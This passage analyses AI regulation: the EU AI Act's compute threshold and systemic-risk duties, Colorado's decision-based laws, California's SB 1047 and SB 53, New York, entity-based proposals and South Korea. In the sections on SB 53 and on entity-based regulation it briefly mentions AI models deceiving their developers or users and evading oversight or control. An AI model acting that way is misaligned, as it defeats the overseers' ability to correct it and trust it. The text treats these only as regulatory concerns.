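### How a model enters the tier

Under Article 51, a model falls into the category if technical evaluations, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also add a model that it decides has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

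The Commission bases such a decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, and how far the model can act autonomously or learn new tasks. They also include the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey objects that nobody knows how to weigh these criteria against each other.

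A model's reach is the right thing to measure for some harms, although Google had dismissed user numbers as a poor signal. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of bias, which becomes a systemic problem when very many people use the same model. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider both a model's capabilities, which are the hazard in the terms used for chemicals, and its reach, which is a measure of exposure.

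The compute threshold simplifies all this. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. This only shifts the burden of proof, so the Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, but the provider can try to show that it isn't.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The developer of a video generator might argue that the model can't write code or answer questions about biology, though the developer would still have to address the risk of fake footage. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can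 ask for a reassessment after six months, but needs new reasons.

Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can often tell before training starts that a model will cross the compute threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for the main training run. The first duty would then apply months before any release, whereas the provider of a CV tool needs to register it only before sale.

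### What Article 55 requires

Once a model is in the tier, its provider has four further duties:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures.
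- Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty matters most for the comparison with risk-based regulation because it starts before release and isn't tied to an intended purpose, so a developer can't meet it by declaring that its chatbot is only for office work. The cybersecurity duty addresses model theft, a danger that ordinary product law handles badly.

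Article 55 sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain. Until there is a formal European standard, providers can rely on a Code of Practice to show that they comply. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must satisfy the Commission that it complies by other means. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested a standard as of October 2026.

### Working out the computation

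For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the computation in the main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

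Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The smaller Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is at 63% of the threshold. Meta could have exceeded it without adding parameters by training the model on about 24 trillion tokens.

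Epoch AI's estimates show where the line fell among well-known models.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |

When the negotiators made their deal, the threshold was just below the leading models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was already far above it.

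Outsiders often can't check these figures because many developers don't publish the number of parameters or tokens. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the computation from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission therefore depends heavily on what developers report.

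### What the sum leaves out

The legal total is somewhat larger than the formula gives. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that Recital 111 also counts computation used for fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and for generating artificial training data. An American executive order of October 2023 set its own reporting threshold of 10^26 but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

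The training total doesn't include computation at the time of use. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and can solve harder problems when given more time. Two models could therefore have the same training total even though one is much more capable because its users pay for an hour of reasoning per question.

Distillation is another gap. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it some of the large model's abilities with relatively little compute. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of training data, this adds 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, to the small model's total. Training the large model took about 47 times as much, but Recital 111 doesn't include that training in its examples of compute that counts toward the small model's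 total.

Developers also keep finding better algorithms and better mixtures of data. Google's paper noted that the link between computation and ability holds only while the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and in practice they all change. For this reason, Kutterer expects any fixed threshold to become outdated.

### Raise the line or lower it?

Meanwhile, more and more models cross the threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 by about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 30 to 165 would give about 65 by the end of 2026. That is a rough guess, and not all of those models fall under the Act, since some developers may never offer theirs in the EU.

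*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would have doubled six times in the three years since the deal, growing by a factor of 64. The threshold would now have to be about 6.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations to have kept pace.

Article 51(3), reprinted by Prighter, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", but no formula adjusts them automatically. Some experts have recommended a threshold of 10^26 with periodic reviews, and Erben and colleagues also proposed regular reviews.

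According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

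Those who want to raise the EU's threshold point out that it now covers models well behind the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues had instead suggested lowering their threshold as algorithms improve.

Both arguments are correct, but they serve different aims. A law meant to catch models that could do severe harm should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the leading models should raise it as the frontier advances. The Act's wording favours the second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This can be defended even on safety grounds, because new and untested abilities tend to appear in those models first. But a model that could help make a weapon is still dangerous when 50 better ones exist, and raising the threshold could release its provider from Article 55 unless the Commission designated the model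 separately.

### Is this still risk-based regulation?

Ebers thinks the Act's rules on systemic risk aren't risk-based, partly because, in his view, they don't depend on the probability of a particular harm. He also complains that they regulate a technology instead of its applications. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so nobody can set precise standards for when its risks become systemic. The Act also leaves providers without guidance on what to look for.

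The text of the Act counts against his view on probability. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a kind of risk, and Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. An effect on society as a whole can also have a probability, as an epidemic or a power cut does. The probability of an AI disaster is hard to estimate, which makes the method difficult to apply but doesn't show that lawmakers chose a different one.

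He is more convincing on technology. Annex III's entry for recruitment applies to any kind of software, whereas the 10^25 threshold rests on one way of building AI. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, likewise sees the thresholds as a significant shift away from technology-neutral law. If a company matched the best models with a tenth of the computation, the presumption would not cover its model, and the Commission would have to notice and step in.

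The best defence of using compute is that it is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. A filter can be crude if it is easy to apply, works early and misses few of the models that matter. Compute does fairly well on the first two because a developer can calculate it before training. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they require a finished or half-finished model and someone obliged to test it.

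The Act mostly follows this logic. Crossing the compute threshold triggers an assessment, and Article 55 then requires the provider to identify and reduce the risks. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore need very different safeguards. This addresses Google's example of the careful and careless developers. The EU's rules for chemical plants similarly combine a threshold with an assessment.

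However, the filter misses any dangerous model that falls below its threshold. The Act relies on the scientific panel and the Commission to spot such a model themselves, and they may learn about it late.

Kutterer also rejects the charge, and finds "no substantial deviation" from the risk-based approach. She argues that lawmakers added a new kind of risk because the technology had changed, and that some risks aren't tied to one use. She is right that risk-based regulation doesn't have to sort by use; the German commission's pyramid and Britain's tolerability bands didn't depend on a list of uses either. But her argument shows only that the new tier has a place in a risk-based law, not that its risk assessments will be any good. She also finds the definitions circular and the benchmarks unclear.

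### The same words in the Digital Services Act

EU lawmakers had used the term "systemic risk" a year earlier in the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The law doesn't define the term, as Carey notes, but it lists the risks that platforms must assess, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. This use of the term has little to do with its meaning in finance, where one bank's failure can cause others to fail.

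These duties depend on reach. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how harmful their content is. The AI Act's systemic-risk category depends mainly on capability, so a model can be in it before it has any customers.

The difference suits the two subjects quite well. A false rumour about a vaccine does society-wide harm only if many people see it, but a single user might do such harm with a model that can help design a pathogen.

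As Kutterer describes it, a study of Russian disinformation for the Commission combined severity (how dangerous a piece of content was in its context) with reach (the number of people exposed to it). The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needed to pose a systemic risk. On the simplest version of this rule, content ten times as dangerous would need only a tenth of the audience. This is ordinary risk assessment applied to harm to society as a whole, which makes it harder to argue that such harm can't be part of risk-based regulation.

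The method doesn't transfer directly to AI models. A platform can count how many people saw a post, but most of what a chatbot writes goes to one person in private. Regulators also had little experience with the method, since the first platforms covered by the rules submitted their assessments only in August 2023, a few months before the AI Act deal.

Companies can contest their status more easily under the AI Act than under the Digital Services Act. Zalando and Amazon had to go to court to challenge their designations as very large platforms, whereas a model provider can put its case to the Commission first. Kutterer suggests that lawmakers allowed this because so little was known about the risks of highly capable models.

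The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a very large platform builds a general-purpose model into its service. A recital in the AI Act presumes that the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is enough, unless significant risks appear that the older law doesn't cover. Kutterer is uneasy about this presumption, partly because it seems to assume that the platform developed the model itself. A search engine that licenses another company's model may know much less about what the model can do.

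### Has the law turned uncertainty into a category?

Carey accepts that general-purpose models need regulation, but argues that the Act has built uncertainty into the law instead of reducing it. He gives the example of EU fisheries, where lawmakers regulated the mesh of fishing nets to let small fish escape because scientists thought this would protect the stock. Experts later questioned the rule, which had written the earlier science into law, because catching the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring.

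He expects worse for AI, where there was less knowledge to begin with. The threshold does not specify which harms the law is meant to prevent, even though it looks precise. Companies must identify those harms themselves or help write the Code of Practice that does so. Carey worries that they will concentrate on risks that engineers can measure and neglect harder questions about fundamental rights.

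This is a fair criticism of the law's clarity, but a weaker argument against the decision to regulate. When nobody can calculate a risk, lawmakers can either wait or act on a provisional category and revise it. The precautionary principle allows them to act if the possible harm is serious enough. Carey's example does show that the revision has to actually happen, and the Commission's delay over the compute threshold isn't encouraging.

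It is also normal to leave the assessment to the company. Operators of chemical plants, for example, write their own safety reports. But the authorities examine those reports before a new plant starts up, whereas Article 55 requires no such check before a developer releases a model. The AI Act therefore relies more on the company's judgment, in a field where companies have less evidence to base it on.

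Carey's other complaint, that a yes-or-no class abandons proportionality, is only partly right. The formal rules put Mistral Large, at 1.1 times the threshold, in the same class as Grok-3, at 46 times. But the high-risk tier for AI systems is also yes-or-no, and few people conclude that it isn't risk-based. Providers' obligations under Article 55 can still be proportionate, since a model with worse risks needs more mitigation.

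The gap he finds between models and systems is more serious. A model can't do anything until somebody builds it into a system, with an interface and perhaps access to email, files or other software. Yet Article 55 applies to the provider of the model. If a company builds a customer-service assistant on a model with systemic risk, the assistant may have only transparency duties, because customer service isn't on the high-risk list. If the company then lets the assistant run code and make payments, the system becomes considerably more dangerous but doesn't necessarily move into a stricter tier.

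The model's provider must assess risks that come from use, so in theory it has to consider such assistants. But it may have thousands of business customers and little idea what each has connected to the model.

Adapting the model doesn't usually make a company responsible for it either. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Very few companies will use anywhere near that much compute to adapt a model.

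Extending the duties to everyone who builds on such a model would close the gap, but Carey recognises that it would burden small companies with assessments they are poorly placed to carry out. A narrower rule could apply only to systems that give a model significant new powers, such as control over money or infrastructure. Lawmakers would then have to write another list, this time of the powers that count.

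## 2024 to 2026: American states and South Korea choose what to regulate

The EU put its rules on uses of AI and its rules on models into a single law, which entered into force in 2024. That year, legislators in Colorado and California each passed a bill with only one of these kinds of rules, though no company ever had to comply with either bill. Colorado's covered decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and California's covered models powerful enough to help cause mass casualties.

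### Colorado regulates decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) called an AI system "high-risk" if, once deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected someone's access to education, employment, lending, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or essential government services, or the price or terms of any of these.

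Developers of such systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. A business that used one also had to have a risk management programme and carry out an impact assessment at least once a year. If it did these things and met a few other requirements, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care.

This is close to the EU's high-risk tier, including an exception for narrow procedural tasks, but discrimination was the only harm that companies had to guard against. Colorado classified systems by what they did once deployed, whereas the EU looks mainly at what the provider intended. A recruiter who asked a general chatbot to pick the best five of fifty CVs would have turned it into a high-risk system, regardless of its marketing. This handles the chatbot problem better than the EU's rules do, at least for hiring. But the act did nothing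 about a system that helps someone design a pathogen, because that isn't a decision about a consumer.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and, according to the National Law Review, urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and a judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

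The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the term "high-risk", along with the impact assessments and the specific duty of care against discrimination. From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people before it uses software to help make a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law's start.

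The new law still regulates by use, but it is hardly risk-based any more, because nobody has to assess how likely the software is to do harm. It is closer to the right to human intervention that France's human rights commission wanted from the EU. However, a rejected applicant can't sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the first year, which they expected to pay for 0.4 of an employee.

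### California regulates costly models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The cost condition has an odd effect over time. If p is the price of one operation in dollars, the smallest run the bill covers is the larger of two numbers:

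10^26 and $100 million / p

At a price of 10^-18 dollars per operation, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price falls to a quarter of that, $100 million buys 4 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold rises to that figure without an amendment to the law.

An earlier version, by contrast, would have covered ever cheaper models as algorithms improved. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that the text the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators replaced that rule with the cost floor after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. Within a few months, the bill's target had changed from a fixed level of danger to the most expensive models. The EU faces the same choice over its own threshold. From 2027, a state agency could have reset the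 compute figure, but not the $100 million.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something with little human oversight that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

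Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model counted as an incident if it increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

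The bill's strictest rule barred a developer from releasing or using a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This is the language of ordinary negligence law, which American lawyers often explain with a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster. P × L is $50 million, so a careful developer would pay for the safeguard.

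SB 1047 therefore used a model's size to determine which developers had to take care, and something like ordinary risk assessment to determine how much care was enough. It departed from risk-based regulation much less than its reputation suggests. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows P. The bill partly avoided the problem by letting courts compare a developer's safety protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models.

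### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives two main reasons. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

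One complaint is that the bill covered too little, and the other is that it covered too much. A few cases show how far a test based on where AI is used would address each complaint.

| Case | Does a size threshold cover it? | Does a test of setting cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple statistical tool rejects job applicants | No | Yes |
| A small biology model designs toxins in an ordinary laboratory | No | No |
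| A frontier model sold as an office assistant can also plan a cyberattack | Yes | No |
| A developer uses an unreleased frontier model to write its own software | Yes | No |
| A large model with no dangerous abilities summarises emails | Yes, needlessly | No |
| A frontier model helps to run a power grid | Yes | Yes |

Size is a poor guide to a model's abilities when they come from something other than a large training run. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it reasoned before answering. It was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Specialised data can also make a small model more capable, as in the biology example.

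Setting misleads when the dangerous user chooses the setting in secret, or when there isn't one yet because the model is still inside the company. These are the cases SB 1047 was for. A test of setting also does nothing about the small biology model, although Newsom had warned about smaller, specialised models in general. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had a better answer. It set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

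Newsom's complaint about basic functions is only partly fair. The bill would have required the developer to assess the model, but wouldn't have required anything of a shop that used it to summarise emails. If the model had no dangerous abilities, the developer's effort would have been wasted, but the developer could only have learned that by testing.

Newsom wrote that California couldn't afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a law that used the same 10^26 threshold and also applied regardless of where a model was used. Its duties were much lighter than the vetoed bill's, and a crude threshold does less damage when developers who meet it only have to disclose information.

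### California's second attempt

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
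|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in question | "Mass casualties" or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Ban on release | If the risk is unreasonable | None |
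| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Internal use | Assessment before use | Regular summaries to the state |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it prevents theft of the model. The company chooses its own risk thresholds. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but they too must report serious incidents.

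Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident above the limits in the table, in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

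Britain's Health and Safety Executive also set a threshold of 50 people, but paired it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. California's statute gives no figure for probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer that estimates the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 can't tell from the statute whether that risk is material.

The definitions also leave gaps. As worded, SB 53's second category covers a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervises it, so a criminal gang that closely directed a model while it shut down hospitals might fall outside the law. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, which is too late to warn anyone about the theft. The law does require a report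 if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 is stronger on internal use, even though it defines "deploying" a model as making it available to someone else. A large developer must explain how it manages the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries and individual incident reports are confidential. The first anonymized public report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the system works.

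Legislators conceded Newsom's point about small models. They wrote in the law's findings that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. They also wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", a standard that any risk-based regulator could use.

### New York follows California

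New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it.

According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's original act also had a $100 million cost floor and covered models distilled from larger ones. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, so the general threshold is again 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and set up an office in its financial regulator to receive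 them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, with the same definition.

Dropping distilled models from the law made it simpler but removed one of the few provisions anywhere covering small models that inherit a large model's abilities.

### Do fixed triggers catch the wrong models?

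Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that none of these thresholds has a strong technical basis. When the Biden administration first used 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had reached it, and none did until Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers of harmless models would then have to write risk frameworks, while a distilled or highly efficient model with the same abilities as a covered one could fall below the threshold.

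The second half of this objection is stronger than the first. The first half is based on the number of models, but SB 53 puts its expensive duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and there will be far fewer than 200 of those. One framework can also cover all of a company's frontier models.

Maldonado wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a definition that changes with technology and is based on capabilities relevant to the risks. She also wants the definition to cover relatively few models. These goals may conflict, as they do in the EU's dispute over its own threshold, because a dangerous capability can become common among models.

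Her view of discrimination and privacy is more persuasive. She would leave them to laws on how AI is used, such as Colorado's, and keep frontier laws for exceptional dangers, with cross-references where the two overlap. In her view, the two approaches serve different purposes, and a state can have both.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legislators should regulate the few companies at the frontier of AI development instead of trying to identify which models or uses to regulate. Dean Ball, who also wrote the earlier proposal for private governance of frontier AI, joined the White House's science office after writing the paper.

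They begin with how hard it has become to say how much computation went into a model. When legislators first chose compute thresholds, about 99% of a model's training computation went into the main training run. By 2025, observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. Legislators would have to decide whether lost computation counts twice when a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and whether every use counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. They would also have to decide whether the law should cover a model's successor if the covered model discovers a design that makes the successor ten times cheaper to train. Legislators could settle these questions, but each state might do so differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay below the threshold.

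Another problem with a trigger based on dangerous abilities is that it gives developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one means having to follow strict rules.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a company's security systems, or a rival government might steal a better training method. Hundreds of small models working together may be more dangerous than one large model, even though each is below the threshold. A developer might also create a danger by connecting a capable agent that knows little biology to a weaker model that knows a lot of it.

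Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think rules on use can fill these gaps. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users may be the ones it deceives, and they would struggle to notice. Rules on use also reach many more businesses. A proposed Texas law, HB 1709, defined decisions so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. This is a good objection to HB 1709 but a weaker one to use-based laws in general, since Colorado's new law excludes advertising, along with calculators, spell-checkers and about a dozen other kinds of software.

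They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because it keeps changing its models and has to keep defending them against new attacks. Regulators approve each drug because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Such a company could report regularly on new abilities it has found in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. They leave open how strict the other duties should be, from simple disclosure to something like the supervision of nuclear plants.

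SB 53 bases its requirements partly on the company and partly on the model. It regulates a company's procedures, and its heaviest duties depend on revenue, but it applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a company's framework has to cover only models above that line. A start-up that raised $3 billion, spent half of it on training in a year and had nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties in California because it has no revenue. The $1 billion spending rule would cover that start-up, and it would also cover a large developer's small models, such as o1-mini.

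Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because the United States has only five to ten such firms.

They admit that rules for the biggest spenders wouldn't be enough if many companies behind the frontier could also build a model that helps with bioweapons, and they have no very good answer beyond making society more resilient. They treat this as a problem for the future, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones, so it may arise soon.

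Spending is also a fairly indirect measure of danger. Bullock and colleagues point out that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that rules built on layers of proxies can stop serving their purpose. A spending trigger adds another proxy, so, like a compute threshold, it works better as a first filter than as a way to decide which models are safe to release.

### Washington against the states

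In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to identify and challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

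An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court, though the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a state change its law. The order criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name, and Skadden thinks the state probably replaced the act in response to such pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the EU's decision to delay its own high-risk rules, which made it harder to argue that Colorado was just keeping up with the EU.

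California's law has fared better. Supporters of a federal override often argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan feared such a patchwork. For frontier models, it has mostly not appeared, because New York and Illinois copied California's definition. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, uses it too. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services approve a federal standard for incident reports that is at least as strict, which developers can then follow instead. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by December 2026.

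SB 1047 failed as completely as Colorado's first act did, so laws on models are not clearly more durable than laws on uses. American states have kept mainly disclosure requirements from both approaches, with disclosure to the public or the government under laws on models and to the person affected under laws on uses.

### South Korea does both

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, defined by a list of uses that includes hiring, lending, health care, energy and drinking water. Businesses that provide such systems must manage the risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, and have people supervise the systems. A separate article covers AI trained with more computation than a threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations. Developers of this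 AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor for safety incidents.

The two sets of duties apply independently. A hiring tool based on simple machine learning can fall under the first, a frontier chatbot under the second, and a frontier model that a bank uses to approve loans under both. The EU has the same arrangement, except that its threshold is ten times lower and it also bans a list of practices. Such a law makes the two approaches hard to describe as rivals, though it doesn't settle whether they share a philosophy.

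Its penalties are mild. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

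## 2025 and 2026: tiers defined by what a model can do

California and South Korea tell developers of the largest models to manage serious risks, but leave most of the method to them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without explaining how. The EU filled this gap in July 2025 with the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter again uses risk tiers, but bases them on what a model can do rather than what people use it for.

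Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Some of the experts had already argued for this kind of regulation. Markus Anderljung, who led the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair, and Yoshua Bengio chaired a working group. The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act.

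### From a list of risks to a decision

A company that signs the Code must write a framework at least two weeks before it releases a model. The framework describes the company's tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and when the company expects its models to reach the next tier. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gets an unredacted copy.

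Suppose the company has now trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The company first lists the risks the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then decides which of these are systemic, adds four that it must include, and writes scenarios for how each could happen.

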